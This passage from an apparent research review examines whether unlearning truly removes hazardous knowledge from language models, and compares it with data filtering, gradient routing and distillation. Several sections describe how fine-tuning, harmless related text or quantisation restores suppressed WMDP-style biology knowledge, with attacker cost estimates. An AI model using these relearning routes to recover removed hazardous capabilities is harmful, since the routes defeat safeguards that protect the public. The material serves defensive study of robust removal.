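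Deeb and Roger used Llama 3, a model with 8 billion weights, and tested gradient difference, RMU and training on incorrect answers. They set the strength of each method so that accuracy on the retained material fell by no more than 5 per cent. Retraining used 628 facts for up to six epochs, and each test used 157 others. Retraining can also make a model better at answering multiple-choice questions in general, so they gave the original model the same retraining and compared the two:

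recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining ÷ accuracy of the original model after retraining

The recovery rate was at least 88 per cent for every method when the model had learned the facts in pretraining, its main training on a large body of text. These facts included the years of historical events, general exam questions, and WMDP questions from which the researchers had removed overlapping items. The recovery rate somewhat overstates how much knowledge survived, because a model that had lost everything would still score 25 per cent by guessing. If the original model scores 70 per cent, for example, a recovery rate of 88 per cent means that the unlearned model scores 61.6 per cent after further training. It has then regained 36.6 of the 45 points above guessing, or 81 per cent.

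On the historical years, Deeb and Roger applied RMU so forcefully that accuracy on the retained material fell to 25 per cent, yet retraining still brought back much of the forgotten material. They also tried RepNoise, a method designed to withstand fine-tuning. After a wider search for effective training settings, fine-tuning brought the treated model to about the same accuracy as the fine-tuned original.

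In another experiment, the researchers made sure that the knowledge was present but hidden. They taught a model random birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then applied unlearning only to the second half, so the first half still contained what it had learned. The model had to hide some people's birthdays while still giving others, which makes a single general block on birthdays less likely. Accuracy on the hidden birthdays fell from 98 to 35 per cent, and retraining on other birthdays quickly raised it to 83 per cent.

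The test can still miss surviving knowledge. If a method hid each fact in a different part of the model, retraining on some facts might not restore the rest. A high recovery rate is therefore good evidence of suppression, while a low one is weaker evidence of erasure. The test also works better for facts than for skills such as programming, which are hard to divide into independent pieces.

### Harmless text can also bring knowledge back

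Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, retrained unlearned models on text that was only loosely related to the answers and did not contain them. For WMDP, they used general background paragraphs based on public articles. GPT-4 rated the models' answers to 70 open questions on a scale of 1 to 10. The original model, Zephyr-7B, averaged 5.92. Unlearning with gradient ascent lowered the average to 1.67, and retraining on the harmless text raised it to 5.20. Unlearning with NPO lowered it to 1.00, and retraining raised it to 5.08.

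These ratings measured how relevant and useful an answer was, not whether the model had recovered a particular fact. Unlearned models often produce broken sentences, so some of the improvement may come from writing coherently again. Hu and colleagues also tested whether a model could produce an exact name. They made the model unlearn material about the Harry Potter books, then retrained it on passages that never mentioned Hermione Granger. After brief unlearning, the retrained model produced her name in more than 70 per cent of tests. Longer unlearning made the name harder to recover.

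Hu and colleagues retrained a model that had undergone RMU. They easily restored its multiple-choice answers but could not get it to complete sentences correctly. Retraining was much more effective when they knew which layer RMU had altered.

To find out why retraining on harmless text restores unlearned knowledge, the researchers taught a model to memorise lists of first names in which "Anthony" was followed by "Mark". After unlearning, the model never produced the pair. They then retrained it on the lists up to "Anthony", leaving out "Mark". When the original lists had contained the pair seven times, 17 steps of retraining restored it in all 100 tests. When they had contained it three times, the model produced it in 23 per cent of tests, and when only once, in none. Unlearning had made each name less likely but had not removed the link between them, so restoring the first name also helped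 to restore the second.

This experiment suggests that text on a related topic works because it restores words associated with the answer. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) argues that the form of the sentences matters more than their topic. Yoon and colleagues re-examined an earlier benchmark in which models had recovered more after training on closely related topics. The sets of text differed in size, so some models had received more training steps. When Yoon and colleagues gave every model the same number of steps and compared their best scores, most of the difference disappeared. For the Harry Potter material, even meaningless Latin filler restored about as much as descriptions of Harry.

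The main experiment used TOFU, a collection of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors. The researchers applied unlearning to ten of these authors and tested whether the model could still give their full names. They then trained one group of models on other questions about the same authors, such as where they were born, and a second group on requests for the full names of different authors. After 50 steps of unlearning by gradient ascent, training on other questions about the same authors restored none of the forgotten names, while training on different authors' names restored them after a few steps.

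This is strong evidence that form matters, because only the questions in the first group contained the authors' names. Yoon and colleagues found a likely cause. Most of the answers began with a phrase such as "The full name of the author is", and unlearning had reduced the probability of this phrase more than that of the names. Training on similar questions about other authors made the phrase likely again, and the model then produced the old names after it.

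They therefore rephrased the questions in the forget set in many ways before unlearning, so that suppressing one phrase would no longer be enough. After 50 steps of unlearning on the rephrased questions, retraining on similar questions did not restore the names. The model also kept more of its other knowledge, partly because it needed fewer unlearning steps.

The two explanations are compatible because in both experiments the words that led to the answer became likely again, and the answer returned with them. It is less clear how far this applies outside such experiments, since TOFU's questions are unusually uniform, and the hazardous material in a real forget set may consist of long scientific articles with no common sentence pattern. Yoon and colleagues' comparison of similarity in the earlier benchmark is weaker evidence than the experiment on authors because the sets differed only slightly.

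### How far unlearning moves the weights

Knowledge can also return without any training. Developers often store a model's weights at lower numerical precision to save memory, which is called quantisation. Zhiwei Zhang, Fali Wang and colleagues found that quantisation alone can restore knowledge that a model seemed to have forgotten, probably because unlearning changes many weights only slightly. Suppose unlearning moves a weight from 0.31 to 0.33. If the quantised model can store only multiples of 0.1, both values round to 0.3 and the change disappears.

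Quantisation adds no new data, so this return resembles unmasking rather than relearning.

Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026) examined the weights directly in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*. They used two-layer networks trained to recognise simple logical rules, such as whether four particular inputs are all on. A researcher can read from these networks' weights which neurons detect which rule. After each network had learned several rules, they removed one or two while preserving the rest.

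They compared gradient ascent with two other methods. The task-vector method trains a copy of the network further on the target rule, measures how its weights change, and applies the opposite change to the original. Distillation trains a new network from random weights to imitate the old one, using only examples that do not involve the target rule. They then retrained each network for up to 60 epochs, either on the target rule or on the other rules alone, and counted the epochs until it recognised at least 80 per cent of the target examples.

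| Method | Median epochs, trained on the target rule | Median epochs, trained on other rules only | Distance from original weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 7 | 37 (54 per cent of runs failed) | 0.000 to 0.002 |
| Task vector | 10 | 14 (17 per cent failed) | 0.004 to 0.017 |
| Distillation | 17 | All runs failed | 0.989 to 1.013 |

The last column gives the cosine distance, which is 0 if two sets of weights point in the same direction and 1 if they are perpendicular. Gradient ascent and the task-vector method barely changed the weights, even though the networks no longer recognised the rule. Retraining on other rules often restored the lost rule, a result similar to free-lunch learning. Recovery was faster when the rules shared inputs. For gradient ascent, the median recovery time fell from 37 epochs to 25, and the share of failed runs fell from 54 to 17 per cent.

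Retraining might have disturbed a fragile block roughly at random, or it might have reversed the erasure. To find out which, Kodama and colleagues measured what fraction of the weight change during retraining lay along the line between the erased and original weights. Suppose erasure changed two weights by (3, 4). If retraining changes them by (−0.6, −0.8), the whole change lies along that line and the fraction is 1. If it changes them by (−0.8, 0.6), the change is perpendicular to the line and the fraction is 0.

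The average fractions ranged from 0.91 to 1.00 for the task-vector method and from 0.71 to 1.00 for gradient ascent. Both ranges are well above the average of about 0.3 to 0.4 expected from random movement. That baseline is high because Kodama and colleagues made the comparison separately for each neuron and rule, which involves only four to eight weights at a time. The fraction does not show whether the weights moved towards their original values or further away, but movement towards them is much more likely because the networks regained the rule.

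These two methods, then, had mainly suppressed the rule. Its original encoding was still nearly intact and overlapped with the encoding of other rules, so training on those rules moved the weights back toward it. The distilled network had never contained the target rule and had no earlier encoding to return to, so it serves as a rough reference for a network never trained on the rule. It took 17 epochs to learn the rule from direct examples, while a network that had undergone gradient ascent took 7, which suggests that the gradient ascent network had kept a useful part of what it once learned.

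The distilled network is an imperfect reference, however, because it did not reach 80 per cent within 60 epochs when Kodama and colleagues retrained it on all the rules together, including the target. Its resistance may therefore have been partly due to difficulty learning additional rules, not only to the absence of old knowledge. Nobody has yet shown that the weights of a large language model follow the same path during recovery.

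### A theory of return through shared parameters

In *When Forgotten Facts Return*, Fazel, Maheri and Haddadi (2026) explain benign relearning mathematically in a simpler kind of model, a knowledge-graph embedding. It represents facts such as "Paris – capital of – France" by assigning a list of numbers to each person, place or thing. All facts about Paris use the same list for Paris. An unlearning method removes one of these facts by changing that list, which makes the model less accurate on other true facts about Paris. Later training on those other facts corrects the errors by moving the numbers back, and this also restores the forgotten fact.

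A version with a single shared parameter shows how much of the unlearning survives. Suppose unlearning moves the parameter by δ, which changes a retained fact's score by φδ. Continued training then moves the parameter by Δ, reducing the squared error on the retained fact. A penalty on large movements, with strength σ, represents the limited length of training. The best value of Δ minimises:

½(φδ + φΔ)² + ½σΔ²

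Setting the derivative to zero gives Δ = −φ²δ / (φ² + σ), so the share of the original change that remains is:

(δ + Δ) / δ = σ / (φ² + σ)

If φ² is 9 and σ is 1, only 10 per cent of the unlearning survives. Longer training means a smaller σ, and when σ is 0.1, about 1 per cent survives. If the retained fact does not depend on the parameter, φ is zero and the whole change survives. Lasting unlearning therefore has to change the model in directions that affect the forgotten fact but not the facts that later training will reinforce. This is impossible if the forgotten fact and the reinforced facts depend on exactly the same directions.

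Fazel and colleagues built an unlearning method that predicts the effect of later training and favours changes that will survive it. Compared with the best existing method for such models, it reduced the return of unlearned facts by 46 to 63 per cent on one standard collection of facts and by 50 to 82 per cent on another. The theory relies on knowing which parameters each fact uses, which is much harder to establish in a language model. The calculation therefore explains a mechanism that may operate in language models, but it does not predict how much a particular model will recover.

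A more general theory concerns alignment training, which teaches models to behave safely. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, predict that later training reverses a change in behaviour more strongly if the change came from narrow, repetitive data. They also predict that the earlier training leaves a trace, so a model regains the reversed behaviour faster when trained again on the original kind of data. Their experiments support the theory. They did not study unlearning, but if the first prediction also holds there, it would help explain why Yoon and colleagues' unlearning lasted longer when the forget set used varied phrasing.

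### Partial recovery and facts added by fine-tuning

Knowledge does not always return in full. In *Simulating Novice Students Using Machine Unlearning and Relearning in Large Language Models*, Song, Guo and Lin (2026) used unlearning to make Mistral-7B behave like a beginner in Python programming. The original model answered about 85 per cent of the test questions correctly. After unlearning, accuracy fell to about 75 per cent with the smallest forget set and below 50 per cent with the largest ones. Retraining on the forgotten questions and answers raised accuracy, but it stayed below the original level, and the gap was larger when more had been unlearned.

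This could mean that some knowledge was gone, or that the retraining was too short or used too few examples. The improvement is also weak evidence that knowledge survived, because the retraining supplied the forgotten answers.

Recovery also depends on where the knowledge came from. Deeb and Roger fine-tuned a model on random birthdays and then applied unlearning. The recovery rate was below 35 per cent for gradient difference and training on incorrect answers, but remained high for RMU. They also retrained a model that had never seen the birthdays, and its best test score was 31.2 per cent. If the fine-tuned model scored close to 100 per cent before unlearning, a recovery rate below 35 per cent is about what nearly complete erasure would produce.

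In *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026) found a similar contrast in models that process images and text. They compared real faces and landmarks, which the models knew from pretraining, with invented ones taught by fine-tuning. With NPO, performance on the invented items collapsed within the first epoch of unlearning, while knowledge of the real ones faded much more slowly. The experiment measured how easily the models forgot and did not test whether the knowledge later returned.

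One reason for the difference is that restoring the weights from before fine-tuning removes a fine-tuned fact without side effects. No comparable earlier version of the model exists for a fact learned in pretraining, because the model learned that fact along with much of its other knowledge. Chew and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, forgetting a pretrained fact must reduce performance on other concepts. Tests that use invented facts, including TOFU, may therefore make unlearning look more thorough than it would be for hazardous knowledge from pretraining.

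### Comparison with a model that never had the knowledge

In *Source-Free Class Relearning*, Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri (2026) made image classifiers forget one category of image, then tried to restore it by retraining only the final layer on entirely artificial data. Several unlearning methods allowed substantial recovery. The researchers then applied the same procedure to classifiers trained from the start without the category, and only some of the unlearning methods allowed more recovery than these classifiers showed. For the other methods, the recovery may show only that the earlier layers had learned features general enough to distinguish a new category.

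Fazel and colleagues used a similar reference for their knowledge graphs, a model retrained without the forgotten facts, and subtracted its improvement from that of the unlearned model. They needed to do this because known facts can imply missing ones, so even the retrained model inferred some of the forgotten facts. They report that in Yoon and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, a language model retrained without the invented authors regained nothing from the harmless text. The names that returned must therefore have survived unlearning.

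The random birthdays were the only facts for which Deeb and Roger had a comparison model that had never been trained on them. For pretrained facts, they relied on the retraining facts being unrelated to the test facts. As long as that holds, retraining can't teach the model the test answers. Hu and colleagues relied mainly on keeping the answers out of the retraining text, and Song and colleagues compared their retrained model with the original rather than with one that had never learned Python. Training a large model again without its hazardous data is usually too expensive to do just for a comparison, but researchers who filter the data before training get such a model anyway.

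## Capabilities kept out or confined during training

A model that has never trained on hazardous material has no earlier encoding of it for further training to restore. Developers can produce such a model by removing the material from the pretraining data. They can also confine what a model learns from the material to weights that they later delete, or train a new model to imitate one that has undergone unlearning. In most published tests, a removed ability returns more slowly after these methods than after unlearning alone, but someone can still teach it to the model again.

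### Filtering the pretraining data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered training data to remove biology that might help someone make a weapon. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens (words or word fragments).

Their filter has two stages. They first used a language model to extract key terms from the 24,453 biology documents in the WMDP forget set, then searched the training data and flagged any document that contained at least two of these terms. This flagged about 8 per cent of the documents. In the second stage, a small classifier selects which flagged documents to remove. Running it took less than 1 per cent of the computation needed to train the model. The strongest version of the filter skips the classifier and removes every flagged document. The researchers repeated a little of the remaining text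 to make up for what was removed.

They also had to repair the WMDP test, because always choosing the longest answer scored 46 per cent. They kept 868 questions that three other models could not answer from the options alone. The filtered models scored at about chance on a second test, in which the model rated each answer without seeing the others. On the multiple-choice questions, they did worse than an unfiltered model, but not as badly as models treated with circuit breaking, a method applied after training that scrambles the activations for hazardous text. Filtering had no apparent effect on tests of common sense, reading and general knowledge outside biology.

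O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on about 300 million tokens of the hazardous-biology documents, over roughly 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this training substantially, and the researchers reported a more than tenfold improvement over earlier safeguards. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking but did not raise the filtered models' scores. This is the expected result if circuit breaking only suppressed the knowledge and the filtered models never acquired it.

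The 10,000 steps of fine-tuning took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, which is not much for an attacker. O'Brien and colleagues argue that good training data would be harder to obtain than computing power, since making the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000. They acknowledge that nobody knows how much data an attacker would need.

They also tried adding documents with deliberately false biology, hoping to make the models even harder to teach. This often raised the filtered models' scores instead, possibly because the documents made them familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

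### Filtering individual words

Removing whole documents can miss short passages on the unwanted subject. For example, GPT-2 learned some basic French from quotations in English documents. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, therefore filtered individual tokens. They tried to remove medical knowledge, as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge, while preserving knowledge of biology, which is closely related.

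Researchers compared two ways of filtering medical tokens while training models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. In loss masking, the model still reads the tokens but does not learn to predict them. Token removal also replaces them with a placeholder, so the model never sees them.

Filtering had a larger effect on larger models. With token removal, the largest model predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computation. With document filtering, the fraction was about one thirtieth. The largest filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Token filtering slightly reduced their scores in biology but not in subjects less related to medicine.

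Rathi and Radford also compared filtering with RMU, the unlearning method that pushes activations for hazardous text towards an arbitrary point. They fine-tuned each model on medical text until it predicted such text as well as the unfiltered model, using whichever learning rate worked fastest. At 1.8 billion weights, token removal required 13 times as much text as RMU, loss masking three times as much, and document filtering 1.5 times as much.

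This last figure is far below the tenfold advantage in *Deep Ignorance*, which also filtered documents. The results do not directly contradict each other, because the two experiments removed knowledge of different subjects, compared filtering with different safeguards and measured recovery differently. But document filtering evidently does not guarantee a large advantage over unlearning.

One objection to filtering is that a model may need to know about a dangerous subject to recognise and refuse questions about it. Rathi and Radford tested this by training models to refuse health questions but answer others. The model with token removal refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered one, without refusing noticeably more of the other questions. The model with document filtering had trouble telling health questions from others. Token removal may help because a model can learn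 to distinguish words it has trained on from words it has not.

### Confining what the model learns

Filtering leaves in any hazardous text that the filter misses. Gradient routing, which Alex Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2024, addresses this by keeping hazardous text in the training data and controlling which weights it updates. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) presents a successor called Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM).

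Before training, they reserve a small part of each layer for the target subject. In their largest model, this was one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP neurons. They then sort the training text into three groups and treat each differently:

- For text that a classifier labels as the target subject, the whole model makes its prediction, but only the reserved weights change.
- For text that they are confident is harmless, they switch the reserved weights off, so the rest of the model learns to work without them.
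- For all remaining text, training proceeds normally and any weight can change.

After training, they set the reserved weights to zero.

For example, suppose a model's output is the sum of an ordinary weight of 2 and a reserved weight of 0, and a hazardous example requires an output of 5. Ordinary training would split the increase equally, raising the weights to 3.5 and 1.5. Deleting the reserved weight would then leave an output of 3.5, so half of what the model had learned from the example would remain. SGTM instead keeps the ordinary weight at 2 and raises the reserved one to 3, so deleting the reserved weight returns the output to 2 and removes everything learned from the example.

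The original method also kept most hazardous text from changing the ordinary weights, but it did so by blocking the training signal as it passed back through the network, which disrupted learning elsewhere. SGTM lets the signal through and discards only the changes to the ordinary weights.

The third group of text will include some hazardous material that the classifier missed. Cloud and colleagues suggested that the reserved weights would absorb much of it, because they already handle the subject and so receive most of the correction. Shilov and colleagues tested this by trying to remove Spanish from a model with 64 million weights, trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. They deliberately left 20 per cent of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had seen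 only 965,000 tokens of it:

leakage = 965,000 / 144,000,000 ≈ 0.7 per cent

With filtering, leakage is 100 per cent by definition, because the model learns normally from any text the filter misses. With SGTM, leakage fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights. It is uncertain whether this trend continues in much larger models. Spanish is also easier to separate from English than dangerous biology is from ordinary biology.

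### The relearning test against RMU

Shilov and colleagues then trained models with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and tried to remove their knowledge of biology. They compared SGTM with RMU and two data filters. The weak filter removed articles classified as biology, and the strict one also removed medicine, chemistry, and earth and environmental science. They fine-tuned each model on an equal mixture of biology and other articles until it predicted biology text as well as an ordinary model did.

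The table also gives a penalty, which measures the loss of other knowledge. A penalty of 38 per cent means an ordinary model could reach the same prediction error with 38 per cent less training computation. A negative penalty means the model did better than the ordinary one.

| Method | Fine-tuning steps to regain biology | Biology tokens used | Penalty on related subjects | Penalty on general knowledge |
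|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million | not given | not given |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million | 7 per cent | −10 per cent |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million | 67 per cent | −15 per cent |
| SGTM | 350 | 92 million | 38 per cent | 5 per cent |

The strictly filtered model is close to one never trained on biology, although some biology probably remained in other articles. The SGTM model took about as long as the filtered model to relearn biology, while the model unlearned with RMU relearned it seven times faster. The original training text contained about 137 million tokens of biology, and the SGTM model needed about two-thirds of that amount to relearn the subject.

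The SGTM model was slightly worse at general knowledge than the filtered models, so it might have relearned slowly because it was weaker overall. To check this, Shilov and colleagues ran the same fine-tuning on versions of the filtered models saved earlier in training, when their general performance was close to the SGTM model's. The SGTM model took about as many steps to regain biology as the weakly filtered model, and it predicted biology less well than the strictly filtered one for roughly the first 100 steps. Weaker general performance is therefore unlikely to explain why SGTM resisted relearning as well as filtering did.

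In the same check, SGTM's error on biology initially fell faster than that of the weakly filtered model, before the two converged. Shilov and colleagues take this as a sign that SGTM had removed some of the knowledge only superficially.

Filtering improved the models' general knowledge because the researchers kept the amount of training constant, so the filtered models trained on more general text in place of the missing articles. SGTM preserved more knowledge of related subjects than the strict filter, but much less than the weak filter.

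A developer might also want to keep a complete copy of the model for trusted users, such as medical researchers. The standard version of SGTM is poor for this purpose because so few weights could learn from the biology articles that its penalty on biology was 85 per cent even before deletion. A version with more reserved weights and looser restrictions had a penalty of 30 per cent before deletion and 88 per cent afterwards. Its complete model was much more useful, but the removal was less thorough.

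### Removable modules for several subjects

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) introduces GRAM, a form of gradient routing for developers who want to give different users different abilities. For each restricted subject, GRAM adds a small module to every layer. A developer can switch any of these modules on or off after training. Filtering would instead require a separate model for each combination of subjects.

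Researchers used GRAM to train a model with 800 million weights on general text and on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. Switching off modules gave results close to those of separately filtered models. GRAM did better than filtering when the researchers labelled only half of the training data. Its error on the restricted subjects then matched that of an ordinary model 60 per cent of the way through training, compared with 85 per cent for filtering.

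Much of a model's improvement on virology papers comes from learning ordinary language, which it can learn from other text, so a figure of 60 per cent does not mean that 60 per cent of the specialised knowledge survived. Comparing the two methods is more informative than looking at either figure alone.

Roland and colleagues also tested models with 50 million to 5 billion weights. GRAM stayed close to filtering at every size, and both removed the restricted subjects more effectively in larger models. Roland and colleagues used only about half a million tokens per subject in their relearning test, far less than the 300 million in *Deep Ignorance*. They expect that an attacker with more data could partly restore the abilities even in filtered models.

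Researchers have since applied gradient routing to larger models, but in fine-tuning rather than pretraining. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) reports experiments on models with 8 billion weights in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding some of its outputs, and on models with 32 billion weights in fine-tuning on examples. These experiments test bad behaviours that a model picks up late in training, so they don't show whether the method could confine knowledge that a model of that size learns in pretraining.

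### Training a new model to imitate an unlearned one

Filtering and gradient routing require developers to decide before pretraining what to remove. Distillation can be useful if they already have a trained model. It trains a new model, the student, to match the next-word probabilities of the existing one, the teacher.

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) first asked whether perfectly imitating a model that lacks an ability would be enough to erase that ability. They trained a model with 100 million weights on equal amounts of English and Korean, and a teacher on the English alone. They then trained two students to match the teacher's outputs on both languages. One student started from the bilingual model's weights and the other from random weights.

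Both students came to behave almost exactly like the teacher. But when the researchers fine-tuned them on Korean, the student that had started from the bilingual model relearned it quickly, while the other took about as long as the teacher. An experiment on removing multiplication and division while keeping addition and subtraction had a similar result. Two models can therefore give nearly identical answers and still differ greatly in how easily a lost ability returns. This is strong evidence that testing a model's outputs alone can't establish that an ability has been erased.

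A developer who needs to remove an ability rarely has a teacher model that never learned it. Lee and colleagues therefore applied ordinary unlearning to the bilingual model and used the result as the teacher for a student with random weights. The student learned the abilities that the teacher still displayed, but relearned Korean much more slowly than the teacher did. They tested gradient difference, RMU and a method that makes the model maximally uncertain about the forget set. Distillation improved all three, in some cases almost to the level of filtering. It worked less well when the unlearning had gone badly, as in the arithmetic test, where RMU had reduced accuracy on addition and subtraction to 62 per cent, compared with 80 per cent for the uncertainty method.

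Training a student from random weights is expensive. Lee and colleagues therefore developed a cheaper version, UNDO, in which the student starts from a damaged copy of the unlearned model. If θ is one of that model's weights and N is a random number, the new weight is:

θ′ = (1 − α)θ + αβN

The number α sets the fraction of the old weight to discard, and β scales the noise. If θ is 0.5, α is 0.6, β is 0.1 and N is 0.2, the new weight is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.212. The student then imitates the undamaged unlearned model until it recovers at least 95 per cent of that model's performance on the abilities meant to be kept, or has gone through the training data once.

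To measure the benefit, they fine-tuned each model on the forgotten material and compared how well it then performed:

robustness = (UNDO − unlearning alone) / (filtering − unlearning alone)

Suppose fine-tuning brings accuracy on multiplication to 80 per cent after unlearning alone, 20 per cent after filtering and 35 per cent after UNDO. Robustness is then (35 − 80) / (20 − 80) = 0.75, so UNDO provides three-quarters of the protection that filtering adds over unlearning alone.

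More damage gave more robustness but took more training to repair. For Korean, the relationship was roughly linear and even an α of 0.2 helped noticeably, whereas for arithmetic α had to be at least 0.55. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60 to 80 per cent of the computation and labels for only 0.01 per cent of the training data. The computation figure excludes training the original model, so a developer who has not yet begun pretraining and can label the data well may still use less computation by filtering.

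UNDO also worked with β set to zero, which only shrinks every weight. Stone and Jupp proved that after uniform shrinkage, relearning some associations tends to harm the others. This may explain the result, though their proof covers only linear networks.

UNDO's results were less impressive on Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about 2 billion weights that the researchers had not trained themselves. In tests on WMDP, the model relearned the hazardous material more slowly than after unlearning alone, but its score on a general knowledge test fell by almost 5 per cent, and some other methods offered a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect they trained the student too briefly, since they used text amounting to only 0.015 per cent of the original pretraining data.

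### What a filtered model can still do

A model can use information that it never learned if someone puts it in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on abstracts of biology papers, and filtered models answered them well when given the relevant abstract. A model that can search the web could find such passages itself, although the user might then be able to find them without its help.

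Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model prevented it from using the abstracts in its prompt. But no combination of safeguards worked when the researchers first fine-tuned the models on hazardous biology and then supplied the abstracts. Shilov and colleagues expect SGTM to be also vulnerable to information in the prompt.

Filtering also seems better suited to removing facts than tendencies. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another group had trained on data without toxic text, and found that these models did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than models trained on unfiltered data. They suggest that detailed scientific knowledge comes from a small number of documents, while a model needs no specialised knowledge to be rude or comply with a harmful request.

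Even when filtering facts, developers have to balance missing hazardous documents against discarding harmless ones. According to Shilov and colleagues, the hazardous-biology filter in *Deep Ignorance* catches 98 per cent of its targets, but only 44 per cent of what it flags is hazardous, so discarding everything it flags removes more harmless documents than hazardous ones. Some useful knowledge may also depend on the same facts as hazardous knowledge, as with vaccines and biological weapons, in which case no method can remove one and leave the other fully intact.

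### The size of the tested models and developers' use of these methods

The largest model in these pretraining experiments had 6.9 billion weights. DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model released in late 2024, has almost a hundred times as many (671 billion). The SGTM models were smaller than either, and orders of magnitude smaller than frontier systems, according to Shilov and colleagues. Their models were too small to give meaningful scores on WMDP, so the researchers measured only how well the models predicted text.

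Filtering removed more capability from larger models, and SGTM leaked less in them. These trends are mostly encouraging, but larger models also learn more from each example. Shilov and colleagues cite research in which the number of malicious documents needed to change a model's behaviour stayed roughly constant as models grew. If the same is true of hazardous documents that a filter misses, larger models will need more accurate filters.

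AI companies already use filtering. Shilov and colleagues cite 2025 documents from OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and Google as evidence that developers are increasingly adopting it, and Rathi and Radford wrote in early 2026 that most leading laboratories did some basic filtering for safety. O'Brien and colleagues reviewed the companies' public statements in 2025 and found none that explained precisely what the developer had removed, how much, or how it had checked the result. Without those details, outsiders can't tell whether a released model would resist relearning as well as the research models did.

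Gradient routing is further from routine use. Several researchers behind SGTM and GRAM work at Anthropic, but Roland and colleagues warn that using GRAM in a commercial model would take considerable effort and complicate training. They have not tested whether the separation between modules persists through the later training that turns a language model into a chatbot.

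## How far the comparison between brains and language models holds

Removal lasts longer when developers act during training than when they alter a finished model. Someone who doubts that removal lasts at all might point to patients and animals that regained a function after losing the tissue that supported it. As an argument, the warning runs:

1. A brain can often support the same function in several ways, so the function can survive or return after damage to the part that carried it.
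2. Trained networks share the features responsible, such as overlapping parts, knowledge spread across many weights and the capacity to learn again.
3. Therefore, if a developer deletes part of a model or trains an ability away, the model's failure on a later test is weak evidence that the ability is gone.

### Testing the argument

Brains recover many functions after damage, but not all. Monkeys regained a useful grip after surgeons cut the direct route from the cortex to the hand, and most people with aphasia improve. But rats could not relearn the lever skill while the input from the thalamus to the striatum stayed silenced, and adults who lose most of the left temporal and parietal language areas often remain severely impaired. *Against cortical reorganisation* notes that even among people who had a stroke around birth, most develop lifelong disabilities, although some have normal language.

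This premise becomes narrower but more useful if, as Makin and Krakauer argue, recovery draws on capacities the surviving tissue already had. A function's chance of returning would then depend on what else in the system could already perform part of it, which a researcher can look for before removing anything.

Experiments on artificial networks directly support the premise about shared features. Some attention heads copy names when the usual heads are missing, and networks that relearn some old associations regain others without practice. But several causes of recovery in brains have no counterpart in a model with fixed weights. Swelling goes down, nerve fibres sprout, and neurons that have been unusually quiet become easier to excite. So a patient's recovery is a poor guide to how much a particular model will recover.

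The conclusion about language models does not depend on the comparison with brains. Even if every brain lesion caused a permanent loss, Deeb and Roger would still have found that retraining a model on some unlearned facts restores others. Neurology mainly contributes methods, such as making a second lesion, preventing practice before a test, and checking whether a patient performs a task the same way as before the damage.

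How weak the evidence is depends on how likely the model would be to fail the test if it still had the knowledge. Bayes' rule expresses this as:

odds of erasure after the test = odds before × P(result if erased) / P(result if suppressed)

A developer learns little when a model fails questions about the forget set, because unlearning trains it to fail them and it will probably do so whether the knowledge was erased or only suppressed. If the probability of failure is 0.95 in both cases, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the failure leaves the odds of erasure unchanged. Slow relearning is more informative. Suppose a model would relearn slowly 90 per cent of the time after erasure and 20 per cent of the time after suppression. The ratio is then 4.5, so a developer who gave erasure a probability of 20 per cent (odds of 1 to 4) should raise it to about 53 per cent (odds of 1.125 to 1) after seeing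 slow relearning. These numbers are invented for illustration.

### The seven cases compared

| Case | What was removed | Main route of return | Speed | Need for practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Touch and hand movement | Part of the cortex, or fibres from it to the spinal cord | Strengthening of surviving pathways, with some new growth | Weeks to months | Speeds recovery, but monkeys without formal training also improved |
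| Language after a left-hemisphere stroke | Part of the language network | Surviving left-hemisphere areas, with some help from the right | Mostly the first months, with smaller gains later | Hard to separate from everyday conversation |
| Blocked functions, such as breathing and learned skills | An area or pathway whose loss also stopped intact parts from working | Release from inhibition, a stronger signal or restored excitability | Immediate to several days once conditions allow | Often none |
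| Damaged artificial networks | Units or weights | Relearning | Often a few passes through the training data | Yes, though unpractised items can also improve |
| Self-repair in language models | Attention heads or whole layers | Backup components, reduced opposition and normalisation | Within the same computation | None |
| Unlearning | Mainly access to the knowledge | Retraining, or sometimes lower numerical precision | Often a few steps to a few epochs | Usually some training, which need not contain the lost facts |
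| Filtering, confinement and distillation | Training examples, or the weights that learned from them | Mostly new learning | Hundreds to thousands of training steps in the main tests | Yes, on the missing subject |

Both brains and artificial networks can regain functions without practice, and both can relearn them. Whether part of the original ability survived therefore predicts the speed of return better than whether the system is biological. The table also compares different kinds of recovery. A paralysed diaphragm that contracts again has regained a movement, while a model that regains 0.7 of a lost logit has only become more likely to choose a particular word.

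### Differences that matter for removal

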